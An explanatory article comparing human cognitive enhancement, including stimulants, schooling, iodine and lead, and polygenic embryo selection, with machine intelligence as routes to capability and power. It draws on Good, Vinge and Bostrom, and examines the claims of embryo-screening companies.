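# Human Cognitive Enhancement and Machine Intelligence Compared as Sources of Capability and Power

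## What is being compared, and by what measures?

Human cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental ability above what it would otherwise have been. Machine intelligence means AI systems that do cognitive work, whatever their method. Both increase what people and organisations can do, and scientists have compared them since the 1950s. The comparison is political as well as technical, because who controls an ability depends on whether it is in a person's head or on a company's servers.

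The most familiar routes work on the brain a person already has. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later book, lists education, infant nutrition, sleep, the prevention of brain disease, and drugs that improve memory, concentration or mental energy. Genetic routes act before birth. In embryo selection, parents going through IVF choose which embryo to implant based on its predicted ability. The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Gene editing would change the variants themselves. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both.

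Machine intelligence puts the ability into software and leaves the human brain unchanged. Whole brain emulation falls between brain implants and AI systems. Technicians would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, and a computer would run a simulation detailed enough to think as that brain did. An emulation would be based on a particular person, but its owner could copy it like any other software.

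### Early proposals, 1956 to 1993

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated intelligence as an engineering problem. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, pointed out that humanity's great advance in mechanical strength came from Watt's steam engine, not from breeding stronger slaves. A steam engine lets a small amount of power at the controls govern a much larger amount from the fuel. Ashby wanted to amplify thought in the same way, and he took thought to be basically selection, or picking a right answer from many candidates. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* quoted his remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers", so the whole difficulty is finding them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains the idea with chess. If a programmer writes down every good move, the program will be no better than its designer,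 but a program that computes more alternatives and records its successes and failures may choose better than the designer can.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) lists four means of doing so: artifacts, language, methodology and training. Engelbart imagined a future architect working at a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the building from any angle and calculates when glare from a window will hit the road. He held that a person's effectiveness has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", so better tools and methods could raise it a long way without changing the brain. He supported this claim with a conceptual framework and the imagined scene, but had no measurements yet.

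The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the argument that has shaped the debate most. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody built one in that time.

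The logic of Good's argument applies to people as well as machines. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's book in 2014, one participant rewrote Good's passage, replacing the machine with an "ultraintelligent person". Improving people is also an intellectual activity, so such a person could produce still better people. Others replied that the next step might need resources beyond that person's reach, and that no single human has time to master every field. Unlike machine improvement, each round of human improvement also has to wait for a child to grow up.

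In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought them very likely much easier than pure AI, since in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved".

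### Bostrom's ranking of the paths

Two decades later Bostrom took the opposite view. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) examines five paths by which a system might come to vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually all areas: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, BCIs, and networks and organisations. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of annotated diagrams on the forum LessWrong, gives his ranking. AI and emulation can each lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement may yield a weak form of it, and can also speed up work on AI and emulation, as can better networks and organisations. BCIs are unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

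"Weak" here means weak relative to AI. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He still ranks this below AI because, as he argued in The Conversation in 2014, the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, lists the reasons he gave in his book. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster, and a designer can use more of them than would fit in a skull. Software is also easy to edit and can be copied without limit, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

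Bostrom had a more practical case against brain-computer interfaces. Brain surgery brings infection, bleeding and sometimes cognitive decline, and a healthy person would accept those risks only for a very large benefit. Most of the benefits are already available through the eyes and hands. The retina alone transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is already equipped to interpret them. Faster input would do little to speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the rest of the brain, and a device that did that would be an implanted artificial general intelligence. This argument is good for signals entering the brain but weaker for signals leaving it. A commenter on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* put the outgoing rate at only a few bits per second, which would leave an implant more room to help.

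Bostrom's ranking compares the highest intelligence each path could reach, based on reasoning about physical limits. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that more computing power would lead to much greater intelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him suggesting that AI research may one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may also face. If so, computers would match people and have quicker access to knowledge, and the gap between the upper limits of human and machine intelligence would be far smaller than Bostrom supposed.

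The path that could lead to the greatest capability is also not necessarily the most likely to succeed. Bostrom thought that emulation and biological enhancement would both probably succeed after enough incremental progress, while the path to AI was less clear and progress might come in jumps. He wrote this before large language models existed, and it is now the most dated part of his comparison.

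The book also distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed. Neuroscientist Christof Koch's review of the book in Scientific American, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, illustrates all three with Einstein. Speed would mean arriving at general relativity within an hour instead of a decade. A collective would be a team of Einsteins, and quality is the difference between Einstein and a person with a severe intellectual disability.

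Each form suits different tasks, which Bostrom calls a difference in "direct reach". He thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, because any one of them could eventually build the others. Vinge had doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He called the fast-thinking kind "weak superhumanity", using "weak" in a different sense from Bostrom's ranking. Genetic selection and drugs are mostly meant to improve the quality of thinking within the human design, while organisations supply the collective form. Machines could in principle take all three forms, since their owners can run them faster, run more of them, or replace them with a better model.

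### Capability, power and whose gain it is

Capability is what an agent or group can do in cognitive tasks, given its resources. Power is control over resources and over what other agents do. Capability is one source of power, and between species it may be the main one. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains. Within a society, capability and power are less closely related. A chemist may discover a drug while her employer's shareholders collect the income from the patent, and an heir may control a fortune without any special ability.

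Vinge saw that the same tool can have either effect. He proposed software to help groups work as a team, but noted that in a political setting it would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by Will MacAskill, considers this problem on a larger scale. It includes AI-enabled autocracies and races to grab resources in space among the challenges that fast AI-driven research would bring. The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about a sudden takeover by one project. Brundage reports his view that intelligence is a name for many separate good mental modules with "no one place to improve it", so no single project could pull far ahead of the rest. If Hanson is right, capability could rise a great deal without power becoming concentrated.

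A gain to one person also differs from a gain to a society. A student who scores higher on an entrance exam takes a place from someone else, and if every applicant improves equally, the same people get in. The applicants may still all do better work afterwards, and a cure that one of them discovers would help people who never took the exam.

Adding up individual gains can also overstate the total gain. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew, which would leave total output flat. His count was unpublished, and he blamed the way science organises attention. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, blamed a shrinking supply of easy problems, saying that each experiment he published had to be harder than the one before. If either explanation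 is right, doubling the number of brilliant researchers should less than double the number of discoveries.

### Five measures and no common unit

Five measures make it possible to compare the routes.

| Measure | What it means | How people usually state it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | How much more an agent can do than it otherwise could | IQ points for people; task scores for machines |
| Lead time | The wait from today until the gain shows up in finished work | Years |
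| Ceiling | The furthest a route could go if development continued | Standard deviations above the mean; physical limits |
| Cost of a further copy | What it takes to produce one more agent of the same ability | Money, and years of growth and training |
| Ownership | Who decides what the new ability does and who collects the proceeds | Law and contracts |

Lead time includes the years a child takes to grow up, so a clinic that selected an embryo perfectly tomorrow would add nothing to research for at least two decades. People and machines differ most plainly in the cost of a further copy, because a new artificial intellect can, as Bostrom put it, start life "fully-fledged", with all the knowledge of its predecessors, while every enhanced child has to go to school.

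The size of the gain is the hardest of the five to compare, because the usual figures for people and for machines measure different things. An IQ score ranks a person against a reference sample. Psychologists set the scale so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. On a bell curve, going from 100 to 110 moves someone from ahead of 50 percent of people to ahead of about 75 percent, while going from 130 to 140 moves someone from ahead of 97.7 percent to ahead of 99.6 percent. These rankings don't measure how much more work the person will get done, and a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

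The ranking also does not show gains that everyone shares. *SRG 4* reports that measured intelligence rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Researchers can see that rise only by scoring new test-takers against old norms, because each new reference sample resets the mean to 100.

Measures of machine capability describe performance on tasks. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a system solves. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Giving the machine an IQ test would not make its results comparable with a person's, because the link between IQ scores and other abilities holds for unaided humans. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, but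 nobody regarded such pairs as the most intelligent minds in history.

*Superintelligence 5* uses the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person sped up tenfold would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. It is not obvious how search time would change with IQ, or what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. *SRG 4* lists as a research question how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at programming or genetics than a person with an IQ of 120.

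Ten IQ points and one doubling of an AI system's time horizon can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose two firms each handle 100 jobs a month, and the system's time horizon doubles from one hour to two. (The example treats the horizon as a sharp cut-off, which it is not.) At the first firm, 30 of the jobs take a skilled person between one and two hours, so the system can now take on 30 more. At the second, most jobs take weeks, and the system can take on only 3 more. Now suppose instead that a drug adds ten IQ points to every employee, and that both firms then finish 110 jobs in the time that 100 used to take. The doubling is worth more than the drug at the first firm (30 jobs against 10) and less at the second (3 against 10). The figure of 110 is a guess that can't be replaced by looking up a number in an IQ table. Someone would have to measure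 it at each firm, on that firm's own work.

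## How much can drugs, training and schooling raise ability?

The drug in that example, which added ten IQ points to every employee, does not exist. Healthy people who take drugs to think better mostly use methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), d-amphetamine and modafinil, which are stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or narcolepsy. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14 percent of people said they had taken such drugs in the past year to improve their performance, up from 5 percent in 2015.

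### Stimulants

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took one of the three drugs or a placebo and then sat cognitive tests. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the average score on the drug minus the average score on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The overall effect was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate. These gains would move a person from the median to ahead of about 55 and 58 percent of people, respectively.

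Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) most, and had no detectable effect on switching between tasks. Modafinil improved only updating (0.28), which means replacing old items in working memory with new ones. The average for d-amphetamine was also 0.21, but results varied so widely between studies that the true effect could be zero. Roberts and colleagues concluded that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. They left out 22 papers that lacked usable data, many of which reported no effect, so the real averages are probably lower.

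Laboratory tests of this kind are short and simple. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) chose the knapsack task to get closer to a hard everyday problem. A participant sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Twelve items give 4,096 possible sets, which is too many to try one by one, so a person needs a method. Forty adults came in on four days at least a week apart and took a different capsule each time, containing either one of the three drugs or a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which.

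Participants worked harder on the drugs. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo, and they moved more items in and out of the knapsack. Their chance of finding the best answer did not change significantly, and the value of what they packed fell slightly. Each move gained them less because they began from a more random first selection. People who were above average on placebo also tended to drop below average on the drugs, while those who were below average tended to rise above it. That last result needs repeating in a larger group, but the pattern of more effort and worse method is clear in all the main measures.

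*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and took an exam the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The grades did not differ significantly. The trial is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one. Students who took the drug before the exam scored about 3 points more out of 72 than the placebo group, but with 25 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. *Enhancement stimulants* describes an earlier double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts. That trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but the researchers found none across many measures of memory, creativity and executive function.

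Brain scans suggest why people on stimulants feel sharper than they perform. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) used data from a study of 11,875 children aged 8 to 11 to compare those who had taken a stimulant on the morning of their scan with those who had not. The groups differed in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, and the differences closely resembled the effect of sleeping longer. Their attention networks did not differ significantly. Five healthy adults scanned on and off methylphenidate showed the same pattern.

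Caffeine has a similar reputation, but its effects also fall short in some trials. In *Acute Caffeine Intake Does Not Modulate Active or Reactive Inhibition* (Altınok, 2026), 36 young adults who took 250 mg were no better at holding back a wrong response. The prescription drugs also carry risks. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* (Oliva, Prudente and colleagues, 2025) pooled 93 randomised trials in patients and found that adverse events were more common on stimulants than on placebo.

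### Training and electrical stimulation

In brain-training programs, people practise tasks such as remembering the order of a string of digits. They get better at those tasks, and often at tasks that closely resemble them, but the gains seldom transfer to tests that look different, and even less often to school or work. Someone who practises with digits may learn to group them into dates, which doesn't help with remembering a legal argument.

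Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often apply it while a person practises a task. If the person then does better on that task, the current may have helped them learn it without raising their general ability.

The stimulant trials also provide little evidence that gains on one task transfer to another. Methylphenidate improved recall in the studies that Roberts and colleagues pooled, but it did not clearly improve scores on an exam that depended on recall. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, a drug's effect on four standard cognitive tests did not predict its effect on the knapsack task. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil are no more effective than computer training, exercise and sleep.

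### Schooling

Of drugs, training and schooling, only schooling has good evidence of raising IQ scores by several points. More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing graduates with school-leavers can't show that education caused the difference in their scores. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore pooled only studies that tried to separate the effect of education from this selection. Across 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, depending on the study method.

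| Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children just old enough to start school with children just too young | 5.23 IQ points |
| People who had to stay at school longer after a change in the law with people who did not | 2.06 IQ points |
| People with different amounts of education but the same earlier test score | 1.20 IQ points |

The comparisons cover different ages and use different methods, so multiplying 5 points by 12 years of school would be a mistake.

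One of the best natural experiments comes from Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Districts made the change at different times, more or less at random. Young men took an IQ test at about 19, when they entered military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each year of school, based on more than 100,000 of these men. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* finds a similar effect using genetic variants associated with longer education instead of a change in the law. It estimates a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year.

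The estimate for higher education is the weakest because it depends on matching people by an earlier test score, which is partly luck. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, but one had a bad day and is really at 114, and the other had a good day and is really at 106. The abler one is more likely to go to university, and will probably score higher at 25 even if university has no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this error, and raises the question of whether there is any benefit.

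It is also unclear how much of the gain from school is general ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach knowledge and skills, which can raise a reasoning score by giving pupils better strategies and practice at taking tests. Years of demanding mental work might also change the brain, according to the same review. The difference may not matter much to an employer, since knowledge and good strategies are useful at work, but it matters to anyone who hopes more schooling would keep adding to intelligence.

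### Making up a deficit

Some of the largest and cheapest gains come from preventing damage. The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a child's brain needs to grow normally before and after birth. A severe iodine shortage in pregnancy can cause intellectual disability in the child, and iodised salt prevents the shortage for very little money. Lead also harms the developing brain, and exposed children score lower on IQ tests. Taking lead out of petrol, paint and water pipes prevents this harm.

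Measures such as supplying iodine and removing lead bring people up to the ability they would have reached in a healthier environment, but not beyond it. A child who already gets enough iodine and has no lead in their body gains nothing from either.

Much of the benefit of stimulants also comes from making up for a deficit. In the data that Kay and colleagues analysed, children with ADHD got better grades and test scores if they took a stimulant, and children short of sleep got better grades. Rested children without ADHD reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a memory task but got no more answers right. The children were not randomly assigned to take the drug, so differences between families could explain part of this. *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways* describes a small trial in men who had gone without sleep, in which both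 drugs made up for some of the loss. Fewer than half the children in Kay's data slept the recommended nine hours, and for most of the others, going to bed earlier would be a better remedy than a stimulant.

### Algernon's law and the ways round it

There is a general reason to expect small gains in people without a deficit. In *Algernon's Law*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) proposed that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is "a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which surgery briefly makes a mouse, and then a man, brilliant.

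Mutations cause small chemical changes all the time, so if one such change could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have appeared long ago. Its carriers would have left more children, and by now everyone would have it. Since people do not have it, the change probably had a drawback.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb for judging enhancements. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe ask why, if a change would be beneficial, we have not already evolved that way. Someone who can't answer should expect a hidden drawback. In their example, mice that scientists engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. The question does not arise when removing a deficit, because evolution has already produced a brain that works well with enough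 iodine and no lead.

One good answer is that the environment has changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, which matters much less now than it did when food was scarce. Caesarean sections have also relaxed the limit that the birth canal sets on the size of a baby's head. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth might therefore have been harmful 50,000 years ago and useful today. The demands on attention have changed too, since hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators, while an accountant has to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate and amphetamine help by shifting the balance from watchfulness towards focus. But participants in the knapsack trial were doing desk work and their method got worse, so a plausible answer does not guarantee that a drug will help. Modafinil lacks even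 a plausible answer, because sleep has functions besides saving energy and nobody fully understands them.

Another answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which differs from what people want. Contraception, for example, benefits people but could never have evolved because it reduces the number of descendants. A person might likewise accept a treatment that improved long-term memory and slightly reduced fertility.

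The remaining answer is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time to. No animal can grow a silicon chip, and schooling fits this answer too, since genes can't supply teachers and books. Selection works one small step at a time, so it can't reach a design that needs several changes at once if each is harmful on its own. An engineer could make them all together, and gene editing in adults is one proposed way to do this. Selection is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population, or about 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

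The philosophers Powell and Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution gets everything right. Bostrom and colleagues replied that they are looking for cases where it doesn't. If they overrate evolution, they will reject some enhancements that would have worked, but the ones they accept will be more likely to work.

Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) raises a problem for the idea that higher intelligence involves a trade-off. If it did, intelligent people should be worse off in some other way, such as health, height or lifespan. They aren't, and many of these traits are positively correlated with intelligence. One likely reason is that harmful mutations and bad childhoods damage both the brain and the body. That would mean there is room for improvement in the genes people already carry. It would not show that a pill can make a healthy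 adult more intelligent without drawbacks, and the trials give no sign of such a pill.

### Three points across a whole population

A gain too small for one person to notice can still matter if everyone gets it. Suppose longer schooling and less exposure to lead raised every adult's IQ by 3 points in a hypothetical country of 10 million adults with an average IQ of 100. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of adults above 130 on the old scale would rise from about 228,000 to about 359,000, an increase of more than half. The number below 70 would fall from about 228,000 to about 139,000.

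The effect on incomes is harder to estimate. *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* suggests that raising intelligence by one standard deviation, with education held constant, adds 4.7 percentage points to the chance of a household income above £52,000. Three IQ points are a fifth of a standard deviation, so they would add just under 1 percentage point, or about 94,000 people in this country, though the true figure could be anywhere from 16,000 to 172,000. Some of those people would only be taking well-paid jobs from others, as with the exam places in the earlier example.

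The same study found that education's direct effect on income was 2.0 to 6.6 times that of intelligence. Raising IQ is therefore only part of the case for another year of school. The country would have to pay for that year again with each new generation.

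## How much could embryo selection and gene editing add, and when?

A child born with a genetic advantage can pass part of it on, which isn't true of an advantage gained through schooling. Parents can already seek a small genetic advantage for their child by choosing among embryos from an IVF cycle. Proposals for larger gains depend on techniques that nobody has yet made safe in people.

### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

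Almost no single gene has much effect on intelligence within the normal range. Thousands of variants, mostly single-letter differences in DNA, each have a tiny effect. To build a polygenic score, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much higher or lower carriers of each variant score on the tests, on average. That estimate becomes the variant's weight, and a person's polygenic score is the sum of the weights for the variants they carry. Someone with three variants worth +0.10, +0.05 and −0.08 points would get +0.07. Real polygenic scores can include millions of variants.

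An IVF cycle begins with hormones that make several eggs ripen at once. The clinic fertilises the eggs, grows the embryos for five or six days and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, a company calculates each embryo's polygenic scores, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021. City News Service's *Super babies* reports that there were hundreds of such children by 2025.

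Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so a polygenic score helps choose among them only if it predicts differences between siblings. This within-family accuracy is usually lower than the score's accuracy among unrelated people. A variant that is common in families that have been well off for generations will seem to raise test scores, even if it has no effect on the brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this error because they grew up in the same family.

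### What the best of ten is worth

The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one is the product of three numbers:

gain = i(n) × r × σ

The first, i(n), is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or SD, of 1). With ten embryos, the highest score will on average be 1.54 SDs above the mean for the couple's embryos. The second, r, is the within-family accuracy, expressed as a correlation. An embryo whose score is 1 SD above its siblings' mean will on average have an IQ r SDs above theirs. The third, σ, is the SD of IQ among siblings. The variance (the SD squared) in IQ among siblings is about half that of the whole population, so σ is 15 divided by the square root of 2, or 10.6 points.

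With ten embryos and an r of 0.44, reportedly about the level of the best current scores, the gain is 1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6, or about 7 IQ points. With five embryos and an r of 0.2, it is 1.16 × 0.2 × 10.6, or about 2.5 points.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.44 | Gain if r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
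| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

The last column matches the estimates that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, which were about 4 points for the best of 2 embryos, 11.5 for the best of 10 and 24 for the best of 1,000. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have an SD of 7.5 points. That requires an r of 0.71, so the score would have to explain half of the variance in IQ between siblings. Their estimates therefore assume a far better predictor than any available then or now.

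In 2019, Karavani and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with the polygenic scores then available. They estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points for a typical cycle with five usable embryos and about 3 points for ten, which is consistent with an r of about 0.2.

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain from selection. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families who chose embryos by their predicted years of education. Choosing from ten embryos instead of one added about ten months of schooling. Adding another ten months would take 1,000 embryos. Gusev calls even ten healthy embryos "quite optimistic".

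These gains are averages over many families, and the result for one child can differ widely from them. At an r of 0.44, the score explains 19 percent of the variance between siblings (0.44 squared). Other genetic differences, upbringing and luck explain the remaining 81 percent. The top-scoring embryo of ten would become the most intelligent of the ten only about one time in four. Karavani and colleagues found a similar pattern for height in large families with grown children. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score was not the tallest.

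The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Some embryos do not survive freezing, some fail to implant and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents may end up with their second or third choice. If each embryo has an even chance of becoming a child and the clinic tries them in order of score, the expected gain among couples who have a child is smaller. At an r of 0.44, it falls from 5.4 points to about 3 with five embryos, and from 7.2 to about 5 with ten. The pseudonymous writer Gwern modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, choosing the best of ten embryos would in theory add about 3 points, but the realistic estimates for the two groups were only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

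### The claims of Herasight and Nucleus

Two companies now say they can do much better than the 2019 estimate. Herasight tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score correlated at 0.41 with results on a short reasoning test among unrelated people and at 0.36 between siblings. After correcting for the test's measurement error, the company's researchers raised the sibling figure to 0.46. The Astral Codex Ten post, whose author declares conflicts of interest, reports that Herasight claims a gain of 6 to 9 points. The formula gives that range for about 6 to 20 embryos.

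Herasight released these results as a preprint in 2025, and a journal published them in 2026. The company did not disclose exactly how it builds the score, because the score is a commercial product. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper because of the missing details. The editors accepted it but noted that outsiders cannot verify the score's accuracy without them. The researchers also tested a score built from published data. That test supported their finding that most of the predictive power remains when siblings are compared with each other, but it can't confirm the accuracy of the score that customers buy.

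Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, launched a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to the company's whitepaper, as reported by the website Freedom Bunker, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would have chosen the lowest without the model, and the top embryo's expected advantage over an average one is half that gap, or about 7 points, a figure the whitepaper also gives. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) notes that the 14.3 points are a gap between predictions, not a guaranteed gain for the child.

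The arithmetic behind the claim is sound. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings, which makes r about 0.44, and the formula then gives 7.2 points for ten embryos. The company also says its score captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability, the part due to variants that many people carry. If so, there is little room for improvement, because the gain rises with the square root of the variance explained. A score that captured all the common variance would raise the gain only from about 7 points to about 9. Gwern reached the same upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten using older data.

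In December 2025, the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening with patients. They called it "a nascent and unproven technology." According to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), there is also no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company uses it on embryos.

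In September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian launch, the advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its IVF+ service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog also found that Nucleus overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height and eye colour, and that Nucleus would appeal.

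The watchdog's finding is compatible with an average gain of 7 points, because a company can raise the average across a thousand families while failing to pick the most intelligent embryo in about three-quarters of them. Parents who read an advertisement about having their "best baby" may well expect more. One patient interviewed for CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents "have your best baby"* (2026) had paid about $10,000, and a doctor at a fertility clinic told the programme that nothing was guaranteed.

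### Noisy tests, ancestry and side effects

Herasight and Nucleus both correct their figures for the unreliability of the UK Biobank test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.607. This random error makes any genetic predictor look weaker than it is, because genetic differences don't explain it. The standard correction divides the predictor's measured correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, which raises Herasight's figure from 0.355 to 0.456.

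Gusev's estimate of the upper limit looks lower partly because it leaves out this correction for test noise. He used a large sibling study's finding that common variants could explain at most 14 percent of the variance in IQ between siblings, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected result of 12.6 percent is within the 14 percent limit, but its corrected result of 21 percent and Nucleus's 19 percent are above it. If the tests behind Gusev's figure were as noisy as the UK Biobank one, the same correction would raise his limit to about 23 percent, or nearly 8 points.

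The correction is right in principle because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on one test. But it assumes that whatever changes between tests is noise and whatever repeats is general ability. On a 13-question test of words and numbers, some of what repeats is specific skill with words and numbers. Herasight therefore repeated its analysis on 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10 who had taken ten different tests. The uncorrected correlation was again 0.36, although these more reliable tests should have given a higher figure. The researchers suggest this is because genes matter less at that age and the DNA data were less complete. After correction the correlation was 0.41, with a wide margin of error. For ten embryos, the estimated gain is 5.8 points using Herasight's uncorrected UK Biobank figure and 7.4 using its corrected one, so the correction adds less than two points.

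Gusev adds that a person's IQ score differs by an average of 8 points between two tests taken a month apart. That is more than the expected gain, so parents could not detect the gain by testing their own child, though it would show up in the average of a thousand such children.

Ancestry makes a larger difference for some families. Most of the people in the training data have European ancestry, a weakness that critics raise in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are often inherited with a nearby variant that does have an effect. These inheritance patterns differ between populations, so a score trained on one population is less accurate in another. Herasight found that its score kept 66 percent of its effect in African Americans. At that rate, a gain of 7.2 points would shrink to under 5.

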